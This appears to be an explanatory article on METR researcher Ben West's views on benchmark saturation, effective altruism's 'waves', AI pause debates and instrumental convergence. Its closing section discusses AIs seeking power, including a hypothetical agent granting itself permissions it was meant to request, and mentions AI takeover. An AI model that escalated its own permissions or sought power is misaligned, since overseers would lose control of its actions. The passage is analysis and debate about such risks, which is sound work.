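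How soon models catch up with the hardest tasks in a test depends heavily on how fast models improve and how fast testers add longer tasks. If the hardest tasks take people 64 hours and the best model has a time horizon of four hours, the model is four doublings behind. If testers double the length of their hardest tasks every year, a model whose horizon doubles every four months closes the gap by two doublings a year and catches up in two years. If its horizon doubles every seven months, catching up takes more than five and a half years.

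Whether capabilities "double" depends on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, another Forum post, noted that time horizons grow exponentially while scores on ECI, the index that Naam used, rise roughly linearly. If an extra hour of time horizon always represented the same amount of progress, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. West's conclusion still holds despite this objection, because models can saturate a test regardless of the scale used to plot the results.

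Saturation matters most when a developer wants to show that a model is safe to release, which AI companies do partly by showing that it cannot do certain dangerous things. A test that the model fails can support this, but passing a test only shows a minimum level of ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher, describes this problem with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Tests had shown that Anthropic's earlier models were not close to automating AI research, but Opus 4.6 reached the top scores. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's survey of its own staff than a test they can inspect.

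Official testers have since reached the same limit. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This strongly supports what West wrote about cybersecurity. His caveat that the problem might be temporary has held up somewhat better for software tasks, since METR had built harder tasks and measured longer horizons by November 2026.

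Building harder tests is getting expensive. The METR researcher calculated that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, as METR's latest rate implies, a test equally hard for the models would then take 32,000 hours. Each task would take one person about eight working weeks, and models would improve again in that time. The researcher expected that by mid-2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

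Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* is more optimistic, suggesting that benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of people's questions about AI, but that the total amount people learn from them may still be growing because models can do so much more. This is compatible with West's argument, since a benchmark can reveal a great deal about which of two models is better at accounting without showing that either is safe.

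Harder tests also help only where someone can recognise a right answer. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gave the example of chess, where people no longer assume a program is wrong when it recommends a move that a grandmaster thinks is bad, because they have seen such programs win. In fields without such an objective result, experts may be unable to tell whether an AI's answer is better than their own or mistaken. A break-in to a computer network either works or does not, so cybersecurity testers can keep building harder networks as long as they can afford to. A research plan is much harder to score. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that employers already struggle to judge people on this kind of work, and warned that the abilities researchers can measure may increasingly differ from the ones that matter.

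Ben West, a researcher at METR, considered several alternatives to benchmarks. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people with real work are more realistic but can take months, and METR's method for studying programmers had become less reliable. Independent auditors could inspect a company's confidential information and publish a summary, though the public would have to trust the auditors. A commenter suggested giving models problems that nobody has solved. Each problem can be used only once, because later models may learn the solution in training, but several models can attempt it at the same time.

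If these methods measure accurately, none of them can make a dangerous model look safe. The researcher pointed out that searching for a reassuring upper limit assumes that AI systems are not yet very dangerous, which will eventually be false if they keep improving.

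## Effective altruism once AI risk became a mainstream concern

In June 2023, while running the Centre for Effective Altruism, West argued that public worry about AI might be changing the movement. His Forum post "Third Wave Effective Altruism" divides EA's history into waves, a term he took from feminism. He adapted the idea of an emerging third wave from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement.

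In the first wave, from 2010 to 2017, EA mainly lacked money and asked better-off people to donate to effective charities. West dated the start of the second wave to around the time people began using the word "longtermism" for the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. By then EA mainly lacked talented people, so it asked students and people early in their careers to change what they worked on.

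West gave two reasons for suspecting a third wave. The first was that the movement had much less money. Markets were down generally, shares in Meta, the source of its largest donor's fortune, had fallen, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of another major donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed. The second was that AI safety had become fairly mainstream. West said that if he had to choose a start date, it might be 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems.

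West was not certain that anything had changed. People often overestimate how unusual their circumstances are, and the well-known people who had endorsed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, had mostly lost interest. To start a discussion, he sketched three possible futures, which he said were not necessarily the most likely.

| | What EA lacks most | What it asks people to do | Flagship cause |
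|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | Money | Donate | Global health and development |
| Second wave | Talent | Change career | Longtermism |
| Possible future: politics and civil society | Political will | Vote and campaign | AI regulation |
| Possible future: forefront of weirdness | Research | Do research | Digital sentience |
| Possible future: return to non-AI causes | Money | Donate | Animal welfare |

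In the first future, the public wants heavy regulation of AI, the technical problems turn out to be fairly easy, and a typical EA project is a petition for a moratorium. In the other two, AI safety becomes a separate field. In one of these, the people who used to work on it move on to subjects that still sound strange, such as whether digital minds can suffer. In the other, they leave EA and the movement goes back to something like its first wave.

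### Was FTX the real turning point?

One commenter dated the third wave from about 10 November 2022, when it became clear that FTX had misled its customers and probably committed fraud. The commenter thought EA had lost trust and potential allies as well as money. West cited a post he had co-written, which found that the collapse had not greatly affected EA's public image. The commenter partly accepted this but still thought FTX had ended the feeling within EA that the movement was on the rise. Someone else asked what would happen once EA needed public support against large technology companies, which would have a strong incentive to remind people of Bankman-Fried.

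In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and some commentators blamed effective altruism (EA). In *Ben_West's Quick takes*, a page of short notes he began in 2021, West repeated that FTX had little effect on the average person's view of EA. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called West's evidence shoddy. He argued that most people form an opinion of a movement only when its decisions start to affect them, and that when they looked up EA they would find FTX. The top five results of his search for "Effective Altruism OpenAI" all mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

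West replied that journalists mentioning FTX did not show that it had changed how people felt. He and Habryka then searched Twitter. West had to read 36 posts to find a reference to FTX, while Habryka, who sorted by date, found three in the first ten. West said this method did not address the important question. He also allowed that opinion might have changed in particular groups, such as OpenAI's staff. Those groups matter more than the average person to a movement trying to influence AI policy, so Habryka's objection is serious even if West was right about the general public.

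Another reader disputed the claim about money. The reader expected total funding without FTX to be about the same as before, and thought EA probably had more money committed than during most of the second wave. Meta's share price was by then only 26% below its peak. West had already added a footnote saying the shares had recovered since his first draft, and had asked for someone to update the figures.

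A reader from outside EA's main hubs objected that the world still desperately needed first-wave work. Many people there come to EA because of poverty and disease, and EA could do more than ask for donations, such as persuading governments to spend their aid budgets better. The objection is fair if "wave" means what most of the movement does, but West was describing its flagship causes, and a cause can lose that position and still receive a lot of money. He had called his table overly simplistic and noted that it left out animal welfare, the cause that first brought him to EA.

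One commenter argued that if EA's needs change about every seven years, it should not devote everything to what the current wave requires. The commenter thought EA should keep some supply of money, talent, new ideas and public support, because nobody knows which it will lack next.

### The debate on pausing AI

West also set out to test what the movement thought of the open letter's demand for a pause. In *Debate series* (West, 2023), he announced that he had asked people to debate on the Forum whether to campaign for one. The 11 contributors included AI researchers, forecasters and a pause activist. West later said that organising the debate took little more than messaging possible authors and people whose feedback they would value, then sending reminders. In his experience, people often don't write about a subject simply because they never thought to, and a deadline solves that.

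Alexander (2023) summarised the result in *Pause For Thought*. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Nobody defended the letter's request for a six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. AI companies would probably need longer than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause. If they became twice as cost-effective, a company could train a model with twice the computing power for the same money as soon as the pause ended, and a sudden jump may be more dangerous than gradual progress.

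Some participants therefore wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have more advanced models to study. The pause could last as long as the more careful developers' lead over their rivals. If the leading Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could stop for almost two years without falling behind. But they may not know how large their lead is or when AI is about to become dangerous.

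David Manheim proposed a regulator that would check the most powerful models before allowing them. Rob Bensinger defended a complete stop, and Holly Elmore argued for taking the case to the public, which was already hostile to AI. Nora Belrose thought a pause would backfire, because the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for companies in countries without one. Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary ban could become permanent, as some bans on genetic engineering had.

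Alexander complained that most people "posted their manifesto and went home". Manheim did change his mind on some points, concluding that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued and that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. If he was right, evidence about how easy AI is to control could eventually settle much of the disagreement. But in 2023, effective altruism had no agreed policy to offer, even though its main fear had just become mainstream.

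### "Situational Awareness" and the question of responsibility

West had considered calling the third wave "EA in a World Where People Actually Listen to Us". In November 2024 he wrote that "Situational Awareness", a long memo by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had become a striking example of people listening. Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can, to arrive soon, and he wanted the United States to build it before China. West used to find it a bit silly and self-important to worry that discussing AI's power might start an arms race, because defence leaders were not going to change policy on the advice of "random internet charity nerds", but he wrote that they were now doing so.

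A US congressional commission had just recommended a national race to build AGI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that the memo might have done so much harm that EA's overall effect on the world was negative. He thought the movement was very good at finding places where one person can have a large influence, but had no good method for deciding what to do there.

Others doubted that EA was responsible. Aschenbrenner had worked for FTX's charitable fund, but a user called JWS said he no longer seemed to identify with EA. David Mathers thought Aschenbrenner clearly was an effective altruist, or had only recently stopped being one, but did not think this made the rest of the movement responsible for everything he did. Michael Dickens argued that the commission had ignored the usual EA position that arms races are bad and losing control of AI is the greater danger.

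Habryka disagreed with Dickens. He had heard that many EA policy staff had been hawkish on China for years, though he thought this only about 50% likely to be true. He also cited EA-linked support for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. A user called Dicentra replied that the main EA-linked policy centre had published research to calm exaggerated fears of Chinese progress, but accepted that the export controls were harder to judge.

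Neither side showed that the memo had influenced the commission. Mathers searched the commission's report and found no mention of Aschenbrenner, and Dickens skimmed the two testimonies from an EA-adjacent organisation without finding a clear call for a race. West's example is therefore weaker than he first suggested. He said he had not meant to judge who counted as an effective altruist, and described the third wave less flatteringly, as outsiders picking up the catchiest EA ideas and turning them into something most effective altruists would barely recognise. He wished people would debate whether EA should stay at the forefront of weirdness now that someone with access to nuclear codes might read what it published.

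### West's verdict on his own post

In a comment probably written between late February and late November 2026, West reassessed the post. He thought he had been reasonably correct to treat the open letter as the point when AI safety became mainstream, but less correct about money, because many people who got rich from AI were now donating to EA causes. In his view, none of his three futures had really happened. The politics and civil society future came closest, since AI safety work increasingly involved the public, but the strong public demand for heavy regulation he had described had not appeared, and the technical problems had not turned out to be easy.

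West offered his possible futures as illustrations, so the ones that did not happen matter little. His mistake about money matters more because funding was one of his two reasons for thinking a new wave had begun. The reader who said in 2023 that funding had already recovered was right to question that reason. The source of the new money then strengthened West's other reason, because the technology that brought EA's concerns into the mainstream also made some of its supporters rich.

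West now saw EA as a sign of people's commitment rather than their stated beliefs. Much of society accepts that AI is dangerous, but few people change careers, donate or make other sacrifices because of it. He expected whistleblowers and people who give away large fractions of their income to come disproportionately from those who know what an insecticide-treated bednet is, a reference to the malaria nets EA donors have long funded. He saw a similar gap in animal welfare, where almost no one acts on the nearly universal view that cruelty is wrong. Global development had moved in roughly the opposite direction, with fewer people now even paying lip service to foreign aid.

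West called this his "current vibe" and gave no figures for it. Working in AI safety also involves less sacrifice than it used to. In 2025, MacAskill estimated that some employers would pay a new technical AI safety researcher around $1 million a year, including shares. Taking such a job shows much less commitment than it did when the field was small and poorly paid.

### MacAskill's larger mission

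MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argued that EA should take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, rather than fade away now that AI safety was a field of its own or return to its original causes. That would include the welfare and rights of AI systems, the use of AI for persuasion or to seize political power, and the governance of space. EA would also continue its work on global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

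He suggested that about half of EA's public debate online should concern this transition, and that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones for now, rising to 30% or more. He argued that few people were working on these problems and that people in EA were well suited to them because of their habit of changing their minds in response to evidence. The movement also seemed to him to lack intellectual direction, and he thought difficult new questions might revive it.

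MacAskill's plan is closest to West's "forefront of weirdness", but West imagined people leaving AI safety for stranger subjects, while MacAskill wanted to add those subjects to the existing list. MacAskill acknowledged that his main arguments would look weak to anyone who thought AI was very likely to take over, because preventing that would matter more than almost anything else. He expected most people interested in the new fields to work elsewhere at first, because there were few organisations to join.

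MacAskill expected hundreds of people with AI wealth to donate billions of dollars, so he thought EA should worry more about using money well than about raising more of it. In 2023, by contrast, West saw a shortage of money. MacAskill also thought EA had become too concerned with its image since FTX and would be controversial whatever it did. West has similarly observed that bad press tends to increase with EA's influence. He thinks success may look like people supporting a policy while hating the campaigners behind it, and pointed out that Martin Luther King was extremely unpopular while Congress was passing civil rights laws.

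### Would capable AIs seek power?

Much of this strategy assumes that advanced AI could be dangerous. A common argument for this is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. In a Forum discussion, a sceptic asked at what level of capability AIs were supposed to turn suddenly to megalomania. West answered that it would happen when megalomania was useful to them. An agent he asks to add a button to his website would not do the job any better by first trying to overthrow the US government, so the fact that it doesn't try is little evidence against instrumental convergence.

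Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI would seek power whenever that helped with its task. The AI would simply add the button whether or not it had this tendency, so seeing it do so should leave the estimate at 30%. Better evidence would come from tasks in which seeking power does help, such as one an agent could finish faster by giving itself permissions it was meant to ask for.

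West accepted part of the sceptics' case. Early work mostly claimed that systems which maximise a reward would seek power. Researchers have proved this for certain setups, but much of modern AI training does not look like reward maximisation, so West thought the claims deserved another look. He also inferred from the criticism that power-seeking should become more common as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. Developers have been moving in that direction, so they can check this prediction.

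West does not assume that work meant to reduce these risks succeeds. He worried that others conclude AI safety work must be good for the world because many of the people doing it are sincere, even though good people sometimes do bad things. He also often met people who thought the experts had things more under control than they did. Belrose's case against a pause and Kulveit's reaction to "Situational Awareness" both describe ways that people who worry about AI could make it more dangerous.

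Some philosophers argue that an action's distant effects are so hard to foresee that nobody can know whether it does more good than harm, a problem they call cluelessness. West said he felt notably less clueless about helping wild animals than about AI safety. He assumed that most people working in AI safety would say the same, though he had not asked many of them. Wild animal welfare is also uncertain, because helping one species can easily harm another.
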